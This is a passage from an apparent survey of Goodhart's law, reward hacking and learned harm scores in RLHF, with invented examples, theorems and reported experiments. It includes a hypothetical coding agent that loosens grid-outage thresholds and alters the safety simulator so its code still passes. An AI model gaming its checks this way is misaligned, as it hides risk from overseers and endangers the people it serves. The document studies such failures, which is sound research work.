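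Two studies from October 2026 show that stated preferences are informative but incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news interests that 698 people had listed with the articles they clicked. The category they read most was on their list 77 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when the researchers shuffled the lists between people. But of all the categories that were either on a person's list or among their most read, an average of only 23 percent were both.

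*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's general priorities matched the qualities they perceived in AI responses, but on average had almost no relation to the text features that the researchers had designed to represent those qualities. Requests about something specific, such as length, better predicted how much weight people gave it when judging responses. A company that asks users whether they value honesty may therefore learn little about which answers those users will reward.

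Milli and colleagues tested what would happen if Twitter chose tweets based on users' answers. They selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement list, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

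If the harm is political hostility, ranking tweets by users' stated preferences could satisfy users while leaving much of the hostility in place. Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. That rule adds a judgement about what is good for public debate, which users' preferences alone do not supply. The test used only twenty tweets per person, so it could not show whether users would welcome more civil posts from their opponents.

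Surveying people months later would capture some consequences that an immediate answer misses, but it could leave out those harmed most. If 30 of 100 users quit a service because they regret the time they spent on it, and the other 70 are content, a survey of current users will find no dissatisfaction.

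## Why optimisation widens the gap between label and harm

A survey that misses the users who quit is inaccurate even if nobody acts on it. If the company then tunes its service to improve the survey results, the error can grow, because driving unhappy users away now improves those results. Optimising against any harm label can widen the gap between the label and the harm in the same way.

### How a limit moves harm

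In an invented example, a haulage company sends ten lorries a day through a town. Each lorry on route A earns the company 1 unit of money and does 1 unit of harm to residents through noise and fumes. Route B is slower and passes more homes, so each lorry there earns 0.9 units and does 2 units of harm. The town has one monitor, on route A, and limits the harm that the monitor records.

| Limit on recorded harm | Lorries on A | Lorries on B | Earnings | Recorded harm | Total harm |
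|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 9.2 | 2 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 20 |

With a limit of 2, recorded harm falls by 80 percent but total harm rises by 80 percent, while the company loses only 8 percent of its earnings. A stricter limit increases total harm further, because each lorry that moves from A to B removes one unit of harm on A and adds two on B.

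The same limit would help if route B were less harmful. If each lorry on B does h units of harm and the limit is c, total harm is

c + (10 − c)h,

which is below the original 10 whenever h is below 1. If B were a motorway far from any homes, with h at 0.5, a limit of 2 would reduce total harm to 6. If there were no second route at all, eight lorries would stay in the depot and total harm would fall to 2. The monitor shows 2 in all of these cases, so the town can't tell from its own figures whether the limit has helped. That depends on what the company does instead.

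If the town monitored both routes and limited total harm to 2, the most the company could earn would be 2, by running two lorries on A. The unmonitored route is therefore worth 7.2 to it. The more an optimiser would have to give up to limit the actual harm, the more it gains from finding a way around the label.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and the goal it stands for. The examples here are invented.

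| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with a harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best scores also means choosing lucky errors | The dosing rule with the fewest recorded lows in a short trial probably also had good luck |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds | A rule that gives almost no insulin causes no lows, but blood sugar climbs dangerously high |
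| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing what it used to track | A clinic sets its monitors to read 10 mg/dL too high, and recorded lows become rarer |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | A contractor with a bonus for few accidents persuades injured workers not to report them |

The variants of Goodhart's law need different remedies. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, the regressional kind is the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can correct for them. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once the search leaves the familiar range.

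A causal failure can occur without bad faith. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an AI system trained on a learned score for the quality of its answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the score may come to increase with length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial failures can start with the incentive itself. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly legendary story about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The haulage company similarly responds to the limit by changing the traffic on route B, which the town had treated as fixed. Several variants of Goodhart's law often occur together, and the label alone rarely shows which are present.

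### Random errors

The regressional case has an exact solution when the errors follow a bell curve. Let H be the true harm of a candidate policy and M the measured harm, with

M = H + ε,

where ε is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to H. Suppose H and ε are both normally distributed, H has mean μ, and the variances are σ_H² and σ_ε². Define

k = σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_ε²),

the share of the variation in measured harm that comes from real differences between policies.

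The covariance of H with M is σ_H², and the variance of M is σ_H² + σ_ε². The quantity H − kM is therefore uncorrelated with M, since

σ_H² − k(σ_H² + σ_ε²) = 0.

For jointly normal quantities, being uncorrelated means being independent. The average of H − kM is then (1 − k)μ whatever M turns out to be, which gives

E[H | M = m] = μ + k(m − μ).

Suppose the candidate dosing policies cause an average of 50 lows a year, with a standard deviation of 10, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 10. Then k is one half, so a policy with 30 measured lows can be expected to cause 40, halfway between its measured figure and the average. If the limit is 35, the policy passes with 5 to spare, although it probably causes about 5 more lows than the limit allows. Decision theorists call this kind of disappointment the optimiser's curse. A user who wants expected harm of at most 35 has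 to set the measured limit at 20.

This failure is mild because the policy with the lowest measured harm still has the lowest expected harm, although its advantage is smaller than measured. The Seldonian test on fresh data also guards against errors from a small sample, but not against errors that both data sets share.

### When large errors are less rare

A few very large errors can do more damage than many small ones. In another invented example, a search covers 10,000 dosing policies, whose true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 lows a year. The measurements are exact except for ten policies, whose monitors failed and recorded no lows. Someone keeps only the policies with the fewest recorded lows.

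| Policies kept | Average recorded lows | Average real lows |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Best 3,000 | 15 | 15 |
| Best 300 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Best 30 | 0.1 | 17 |
| Best 10 | 0 | 50 |

Selecting policies for low labelled harm works very well at first. But the ten policies whose harm the label misses always pass, so they make up more of the group as it shrinks. The ten policies with the lowest labelled harm are no better than ten chosen at random.

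El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove when this sort of reversal happens. They write the measure as the goal plus an independent error and ask what happens to the goal as selection tightens. Higher values of the goal are better, so for a harm label the goal would be the absence of harm. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They become rare much more slowly under a power law than under a bell curve.

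| Goal | Error | Effect of ever tighter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving, though the measure slowly becomes less informative |
| Limited range | Exponential | The goal improves, then levels off |
| Limited range | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law, with a thinner tail than the goal | The measure remains excellent |
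| Power law | Power law, with a much thicker tail than the goal | Among the top scores, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated |

Their explanation depends on how far an error overshoots the minimum needed for selection. If a power-law error has to be at least x, its average is a fixed multiple of x, such as 5/3 of x. Suppose an option needs a measure of at least 12 to be selected. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 12. Such errors average 20, so its average measure is 20. An option with a goal value of 3 needs an error of at least 9. Those errors average 15, so its average measure is 18. Among the selected options, the worse one therefore tends to score higher. Exponential errors overshoot by the same amount on average whatever the minimum, so the worse option loses this advantage.

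A high correlation between measure and goal offers little protection if the measure's errors have a thick tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive when the goal has a limited range and the errors follow a power law. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.99, selection is safe down to about one option in 50 billion by their rough formula. These cut-offs are sensitive to the assumptions, and when the goal also follows a power law, selection must be much tighter before it becomes counterproductive.

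El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer what they have been watching. The measure estimated users' satisfaction but understated how easily they formed habits. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a true satisfaction score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this toy model compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a thick tail can arise from an ordinary mistake about how people respond.

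### When the worst harms are the least recorded

Those theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for harm. If the users who most regret a service have already quit, the error is largest where the harm is greatest.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They call the law benign if the measure becomes uninformative but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum.

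With normal distributions, a link between goal and error changes little. If the goal has variance a, the error has a smaller variance b, and their covariance is c, the average goal among options with a measure above a high threshold m is approximately

m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This keeps rising with m, so the effect is benign. When c is 0, m is multiplied by a/(a + b), the same fraction as k in the dosing example.

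Their other case is a strong one. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and options with low goals tend to have large errors. The average goal among options with a measure above m is then approximately

(η/m)^(b − 1),

where η is the smallest possible error and b now describes how thin the tail of the error is. With η at 1 and m at 10, the average goal falls to about 0.01 if b is 3 and about 0.001 if b is 4. A thinner tail, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results would suggest is safer, does more damage here. In this case large errors are rarer, but each is a surer sign of a low goal.

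Optimisation can do even more damage when the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which tighter selection makes the goal fall without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. A thicker tail of errors where the goal is worse is enough to cause this. A validation study that reports only the average error and its spread would not reveal the danger.

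### Proxies that leave something out

A measure can also omit part of what matters, as the monitor on route A does. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a robot that changes the world to maximise a proxy. In its model, people always want more of several attributes of the world, but the proxy covers only some of them. Every attribute uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible value.

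They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value. Otherwise, the robot could still raise its score by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's value is the sum of its scores on these four, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. As the system raises those two equally, the total climbs to 20, with all four at 5. The total then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and the others at zero, even though the proxy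 rises throughout.

A second theorem shows that full optimisation pushes utility below any chosen level u, provided that the omitted attribute's lowest possible value is low enough. It applies if, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that sacrificing more and more of one attribute for another eventually makes utility drop below u. One state in that set has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute can fall further, the robot can beat that score by sacrificing more of it, so full optimisation must end outside the set, where utility is below u.

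In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects to that last condition. Neth considers a world with two attributes, happiness and beauty, and a proxy that includes only happiness. Optimising the proxy reduces beauty to zero and brings total value to about 4.25, which is a gain if both attributes start at 2 but a loss if both start at 3. Whether optimisation does harm therefore depends on the starting point and on how far the omitted attribute can fall. For instance, harm in the town can't exceed 20 if there are only ten lorries.

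Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Leaving an attribute out of a proxy can also be harmless. If two attributes take the same resources but one is worth twice as much, a proxy that includes only the more valuable one leads to the best result. Neth's criticisms weaken the claim that any incomplete proxy eventually brings disaster, but they don't affect the first theorem, which matters more for harm labels because it shows the direction in which optimisation pushes.

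### Proxies that cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can lower the expected true reward. They show that simplifying the true reward, by leaving terms out or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, usually fails to produce an unhackable proxy.

The paper's main theorem covers any set of policies that can vary continuously in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same score. *Defining and characterising reward hacking*, a forum post about the paper, outlines a simple proof for the case in which a policy can also depend on past events. The proof starts with one policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both.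 Playing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise gives every level of reward in between as λ varies.

Any other policy matches some mixture in proxy reward and some mixture in true reward. Suppose these mixtures differ, say with λ = 0.4 for the proxy and λ = 0.6 for the true reward. Switching from that policy to the mixture with λ = 0.5 would then raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. This can't happen if the proxy is unhackable, so the two mixtures must be the same for every policy, and the proxy and true rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

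The result depends on having so many policies to choose from. If only three are available, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a cruder proxy that scores them 1, 1 and 2 is unhackable. A designer therefore has more hope of a safe proxy when the search covers 27 dosing ranges than when it covers every possible behaviour of a neural network. The theorem also counts any reversal, however small, and does not cover whether training would find it.

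### Capable agents and fixed rewards

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) concerns agents that understand their environment much better than the designer did when choosing the reward. It describes a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. The agent's reward depends on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes reduce recorded outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

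The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates a general theorem. Marklund and colleagues compare ignorance about how to act with ignorance about what to pursue. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A highly capable robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† set between the two robots' performance levels.

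To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. V̄ and σ̄ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the best proxy chosen without any information. D measures how different two probabilities are. A capable agent that tries to bring about a particular outcome succeeds with some probability, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest such probability for any outcome.

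The proof for a simple case divides all outcomes into 1/p groups. Only one group will be achievable, and the designer doesn't know which. The proxy therefore has to identify a safe outcome in every group, and identifying each one takes information.

The difficulty of meeting this requirement depends on numbers the theorem does not supply. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to provide. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures, because describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. The bound reaches that size only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all conceivable ones.

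The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because people usually teach by example and rely on the learner to generalise. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would remain very large, but they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

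Marklund and colleagues' other main finding, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. Suppose the agent starts with a random choice among the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment. It then shifts towards those with a higher proxy reward, but is penalised for moving away from the starting mixture. They prove that however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some degree of optimisation will beat the starting point, provided that some of those policies may really be better than others. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the right amount of optimisation.

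### What changes when the proxy is a limit

Most of these theorems describe an optimiser that maximises the proxy. Using the proxy as a limit instead changes the result in both directions.

The limit has one clear advantage over a charge on each unit of recorded harm. It does not reward reductions beyond what it requires, so there is less pressure towards the extreme scores where a proxy is least reliable. In the haulage example, any charge above 0.1 would make route B more profitable for every lorry, so all ten would move there and total harm would reach 20. A limit of 2 leaves two lorries on A, and total harm is 18.

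The objective still affects which solution gets chosen. Suppose a clinic considers the 10,000 dosing policies and sets a limit of three recorded lows a year. About 310 policies pass, including the ten with failed monitors, and they cause an average of about three real lows a year. The limit would work well if the clinic picked one of these policies at random, but an algorithm picks the one with the greatest benefit. If more aggressive dosing controls high blood sugar better but causes more lows, the algorithm will pick the most aggressive of the ten policies with failed monitors, which causes about 91 lows a year on average.

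Minimising recorded lows would have led to one of the same ten policies, but with an average of 50 real lows. Minimising a harm label at least favours less harm wherever the label is accurate. Under a constraint, an objective that increases with the harm favours policies with a lot of real harm and little recorded harm. If benefit were unrelated to lows, the algorithm would pick a policy with a failed monitor only about 3 percent of the time. The danger therefore depends on how closely the objective is linked to the harm and on the quality of the label.

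Manheim and Garrabrant's model already resembles a constraint because it keeps every option whose proxy passes a threshold. That threshold is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem also applies to harm constraints almost unchanged. If increasing an unlabelled harm would allow more benefit without pushing any labelled harm over its limit, the system has not yet reached its optimum.

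Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not apply to constraints in the same way, because a proxy in a constraint only has to exclude policies that are too harmful, while a proxy in the objective has to rank policies correctly. If measured harm is never lower than real harm, every policy within the measured limit is also within the real one, even if the measure ranks policies badly. For example, a clinic could count every missing reading as a low, and the ten policies with failed monitors would then exceed the limit. The drawback is that some good policies would exceed it too.

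Marklund and colleagues' bound can also apply to limits, since a designer can express a ban on certain outcomes by giving them a very low proxy reward. Goldilocks' Law depends instead on a limit on how far the agent may move from familiar behaviour. Prinster and colleagues similarly cap how much more likely an action may become. Their cap restricts the search itself, so it offers some protection against harms that the label misses, as long as the familiar behaviour was safe.

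### How often optimisation backfires

Theorems about unlimited optimisation give little indication of how quickly problems arise, or whether a real system will ever optimise that far. Neth makes this point about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), and NeurIPS's published summary of the paper's peer reviews mentions a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

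Karwowski and colleagues provide some evidence about typical cases. They tested 30,400 combinations of environment, true reward and proxy, and the true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of these experiments. The environments were small, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random worlds of up to 512 states. They drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward and made the proxies by blending the two in different proportions.

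In about four-fifths of cases, optimising the proxy harder never reduced the true reward below its earlier peak. This counts against the view that optimising an imperfect proxy always backfires. The exact percentage is less informative, because it depends on how the researchers chose the worlds and proxies, and because even a tiny drop in true reward counted. Nobody in these worlds was trying to exploit the proxy, and real designers don't choose their proxies at random.

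Karwowski and colleagues offer an explanation that is more general than the percentage. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and the true reward and the proxy are directions in that space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from a point inside the shape also increases the true reward. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, which may reduce the true reward. This is less likely when the angle is small, but becomes more likely with more optimisation because the path meets more sides.

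A limit on average recorded harm adds another flat side to the shape. The haulage company's path heads towards route A, meets the limit and turns towards B. Karwowski and colleagues did not test harm limits, so the 19.3 percent is not an estimate of how often such limits backfire.

They also derive a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should end when the gain in proxy reward, per unit of distance moved, drops below

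sin(θ) × the proxy's steepest possible rate of gain.

With θ at 30 degrees, training stops once progress falls below half the steepest possible rate. The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it often stopped training too soon, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 percent depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than the designer believes, the guarantee no longer holds.

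Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, against the sceptics, that strong failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under enough optimisation, because the gap between proxy and goal is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Their claim about the default goes beyond the evidence, because Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that normally distributed errors are benign even when they depend on the goal, and nobody has yet measured which kinds of error real harm labels typically have.

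Maier and colleagues' other claim, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, is harder to answer. Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires an upper bound on the angle, and applying the theorems about tails requires knowing how the largest errors behave, which is the hardest thing to learn from ordinary data. Watching the proxy doesn't help either. As the search through 10,000 dosing policies narrows, the average number of recorded lows falls at every step, but the actual number starts to rise again well before the end.

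## Learned harm scores in language models

Nobody can read and label every response that a language model produces during training, so developers collect human judgements on a sample of responses and train a second model to predict them. This cost model gives each response a harmfulness score, and developers apply the limit on harm to that score. The score is a proxy for the human labels, which are themselves a proxy for the harm.

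### From comparisons to scores

Many chatbots learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost model for harm. Paid workers first marked each response as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

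The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. Let C(x, y) be the cost of response y to prompt x. The probability that people judge response A more harmful than response B is

P(A is more harmful than B) = σ(C(x, A) − C(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the cost model until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons. Scores of 3 and 1, for example, imply a probability of 88 percent.

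Only the difference between two scores matters in this formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Comparisons can show which of two responses is worse, but not whether either is harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore also used the safe and harmful labels, adding a penalty of −log σ(s · C) for each response, where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. A safe response with a score of 2 has a penalty of 2.13, while one with a score of −2 has a penalty of 0.13. This pushes the scores of safe responses below zero and those of harmful responses above it.

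The cost models matched the workers' judgements only roughly. They ranked 70 to 76 percent of test pairs correctly and classified 85 to 96 percent of responses correctly as safe or harmful. The workers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5 percent of the time, so some of the error reflects disagreement about what counts as harm.

### Keeping the average score under a limit

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that for all possible responses, so they limited the average:

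maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where R is the reward model's helpfulness score and d is a setting that makes the limit stricter. As with the simulated robots, a low average can hide a few very costly cases.

They enforced the limit with a penalty weight that rises when the average harm score is too high and falls when it is low enough. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge.

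Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and went through the whole process three times. Each round used new responses and new human labels, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous version. The share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. This is good evidence that limiting a learned score can reduce the share of responses people label harmful. But the test prompts resembled the training prompts and covered the same 14 categories, so the result is weak evidence about other harms.

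### Adding a test on fresh prompts

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the average cost will stay within the limit on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a Seldonian guarantee. HC-RLHF trains the language model on some of the prompts, then uses the cost model to score the language model's responses to the rest. It returns the language model only if an upper bound on the average cost is within the user's limit, τ. The probability that it returns a language model whose true average cost exceeds τ is then at most about δ.

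The researchers ran 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, setting δ to 0.1 and τ to 0, and had no failures. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4 percent of the time. The result supports the theorem, but every candidate passed its test, so the researchers never saw the test stop an unsafe model.

A second experiment used a larger model and stricter limits, with one run of each method at each limit. The table shows whether the average cost stayed within the limit on a large set of new data.

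| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both experiments use the cost model as the judge. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 judged responses to 100 new prompts. On harmlessness, HC-RLHF won 46 percent of the comparisons with Safe RLHF, tied 25 percent and lost 29 percent. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. On helpfulness, HC-RLHF won 55 percent and lost 30 percent.

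The 29 percent loss rate does not contradict the guarantee, because the theorem applies to the average score rather than to GPT-4's ratings. A response can also be safe even when it is the more harmful of the two being compared.

### A guarantee about the score

Suppose real harm, H, could be measured on the same scale as the cost score. Then

E[H] = E[C] + E[H − C].

HC-RLHF's theorem and its failure rate both concern E[C], the expected score from the cost model. The other term, E[H − C], is the expected harm that the score misses. Testing on fresh prompts cannot measure this term, because the same cost model scores the responses.

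In an invented example, 5 percent of a chatbot's responses recommend a dangerous dose of medicine in a calm, professional tone. The cost model scores these responses −4 when their real harm is 30, and scores all others correctly. If the average score is −1, the chatbot meets a limit of zero. But correcting the error adds 0.05 × 34 = 1.7 to the average, so the real average is 0.7, which is over the limit.

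HC-RLHF also leaves out the penalty that Dai and colleagues used to separate safe responses from harmful ones. Its cost model learns only from comparisons between responses, which do not determine where zero falls. A limit of 0 or −12 therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. Requiring the average cost to be no higher than the current model's would avoid this problem, because adding the same amount to every score would not change which average is higher.

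The paper also warns that the guarantee may weaken once people use the model, because harmful prompts that were rare in training may become more common and users may rephrase requests to evade detection. Users who search for such phrasings will tend to find the ones where the score misses the most harm.

### Constraining the whole range of scores

HC-RLHF still limits an average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a method called RAD, which compares the full range of a model's costs with the range before this training. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of responses does not exceed. Ideally, the new model's Q would be no higher than the old model's at every q, a condition known as first-order stochastic dominance. RAD uses a looser constraint,

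∫ w(q) · max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ, with q running from 0 to 1,

where the weights w(q) average 1 and κ is the required improvement. Putting all the weight on the highest costs focuses the constraint on CVaR, the average of the worst cases.

The formula counts only decreases in harm scores, not increases. Suppose the lowest 90 percent of scores fall by 20 and the highest 10 percent rise by 50. With equal weights the total is 18, well above the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. With all the weight on the highest 10 percent, the total is zero and the model fails. Their guarantee of a lower overall risk therefore holds only if any such increases are small enough.

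They tested RAD on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, which they had not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The table gives averages over three training runs for five of the seven weightings.

| Weighting | RAD wins | Tie | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Highest costs only (CVaR) | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
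| Increasing as a power of q | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Increasing exponentially | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Increasing by the Wang formula, from insurance | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |

RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF. The power and exponential weightings led by 8 to 10 points, which suggests that giving more weight to the worst cases helps on unfamiliar prompts. The evidence is weak because the CVaR version led by less than 4 points and its win rate varied by about 8 points between runs.

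RAD's scores also come from a cost model, trained on the same human preference data as HC-RLHF's and with the same Bradley–Terry method. The dangerous medical advice scores −4, which places it among the responses scored as harmless, so giving more weight to the highest scores would not expose it.

Using the scores after training does not remove this problem either. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged, generate several responses and select the one with the highest reward minus weighted cost, R − λC. Their theory takes the cost model as given, and they warn that λ may be badly set if users' prompts differ from those used to choose it.

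### Checking the cost model against people

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared the Safe RLHF cost model with expert judgement on 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. They also tested their own cost model, a classifier trained on safe and harmful labels without comparisons between responses.

| Cost model | Rated safe | Experts agreed | Experts judged unsafe |
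|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues' classifier | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The experts confirmed at least 714 of the responses as safe, so the Safe RLHF cost model must have rejected at least 628 safe ones. About 9 percent of the responses that each model rated safe were unsafe according to the experts, so the Safe RLHF model's safe ratings were no more reliable than the other model's, even though it rejected far more responses.

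Many of the cost model's mistakes involved alarming words. For example, one prompt was about how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the response advised calling a locksmith. The model rated this response unsafe. It gave the same rating to a refusal to help someone obtain government data, apparently because the refusal described the method as dangerous and unethical.

The pattern was similar on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that sound harmful. The Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07 out of 1 when judging a Safe RLHF model's responses, compared with 0.89 for people.

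These figures are far below the accuracy of 85 percent or more that Dai and colleagues reported. The choice of data may explain part of the gap, since the 1,000 prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own test set and they had trained their classifier on data labelled under the same rules. XSTest is a fairer comparison because they did not train on it. The results show that high accuracy on familiar responses may not carry over to others, but they don't give a general error rate for cost models.

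Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to the comparisons. Five responses to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so they argue that the ranking can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's score above zero. This explanation is doubtful because Dai and colleagues' formula includes two label penalties for every comparison, but the errors exist even if the explanation is wrong.

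### What happens when training uses the score

A cost model that agrees well with people on ordinary responses may still fail once training searches for responses with good scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this effect for reward models. Because human judgements are expensive, the OpenAI researchers instead used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, the gold model's score first rose and then fell.

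They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which describes how far the responses have moved from those of the original model. When they generated many responses and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd).

With reinforcement learning, it followed R = d(α − β log d). In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the reward model's errors undo it. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best result comes from choosing among about 1,400 responses, and the gain falls to zero at d = 5.

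Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original version, as HC-RLHF and RAD also do, had about the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

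*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much additional data helps, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain in gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. The paper's theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows with log M. In the simplest case, doubling that amount requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

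A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test may not train a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using other models as judges. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher gold rating. The gold rating of one model trained with a reasoning judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501.

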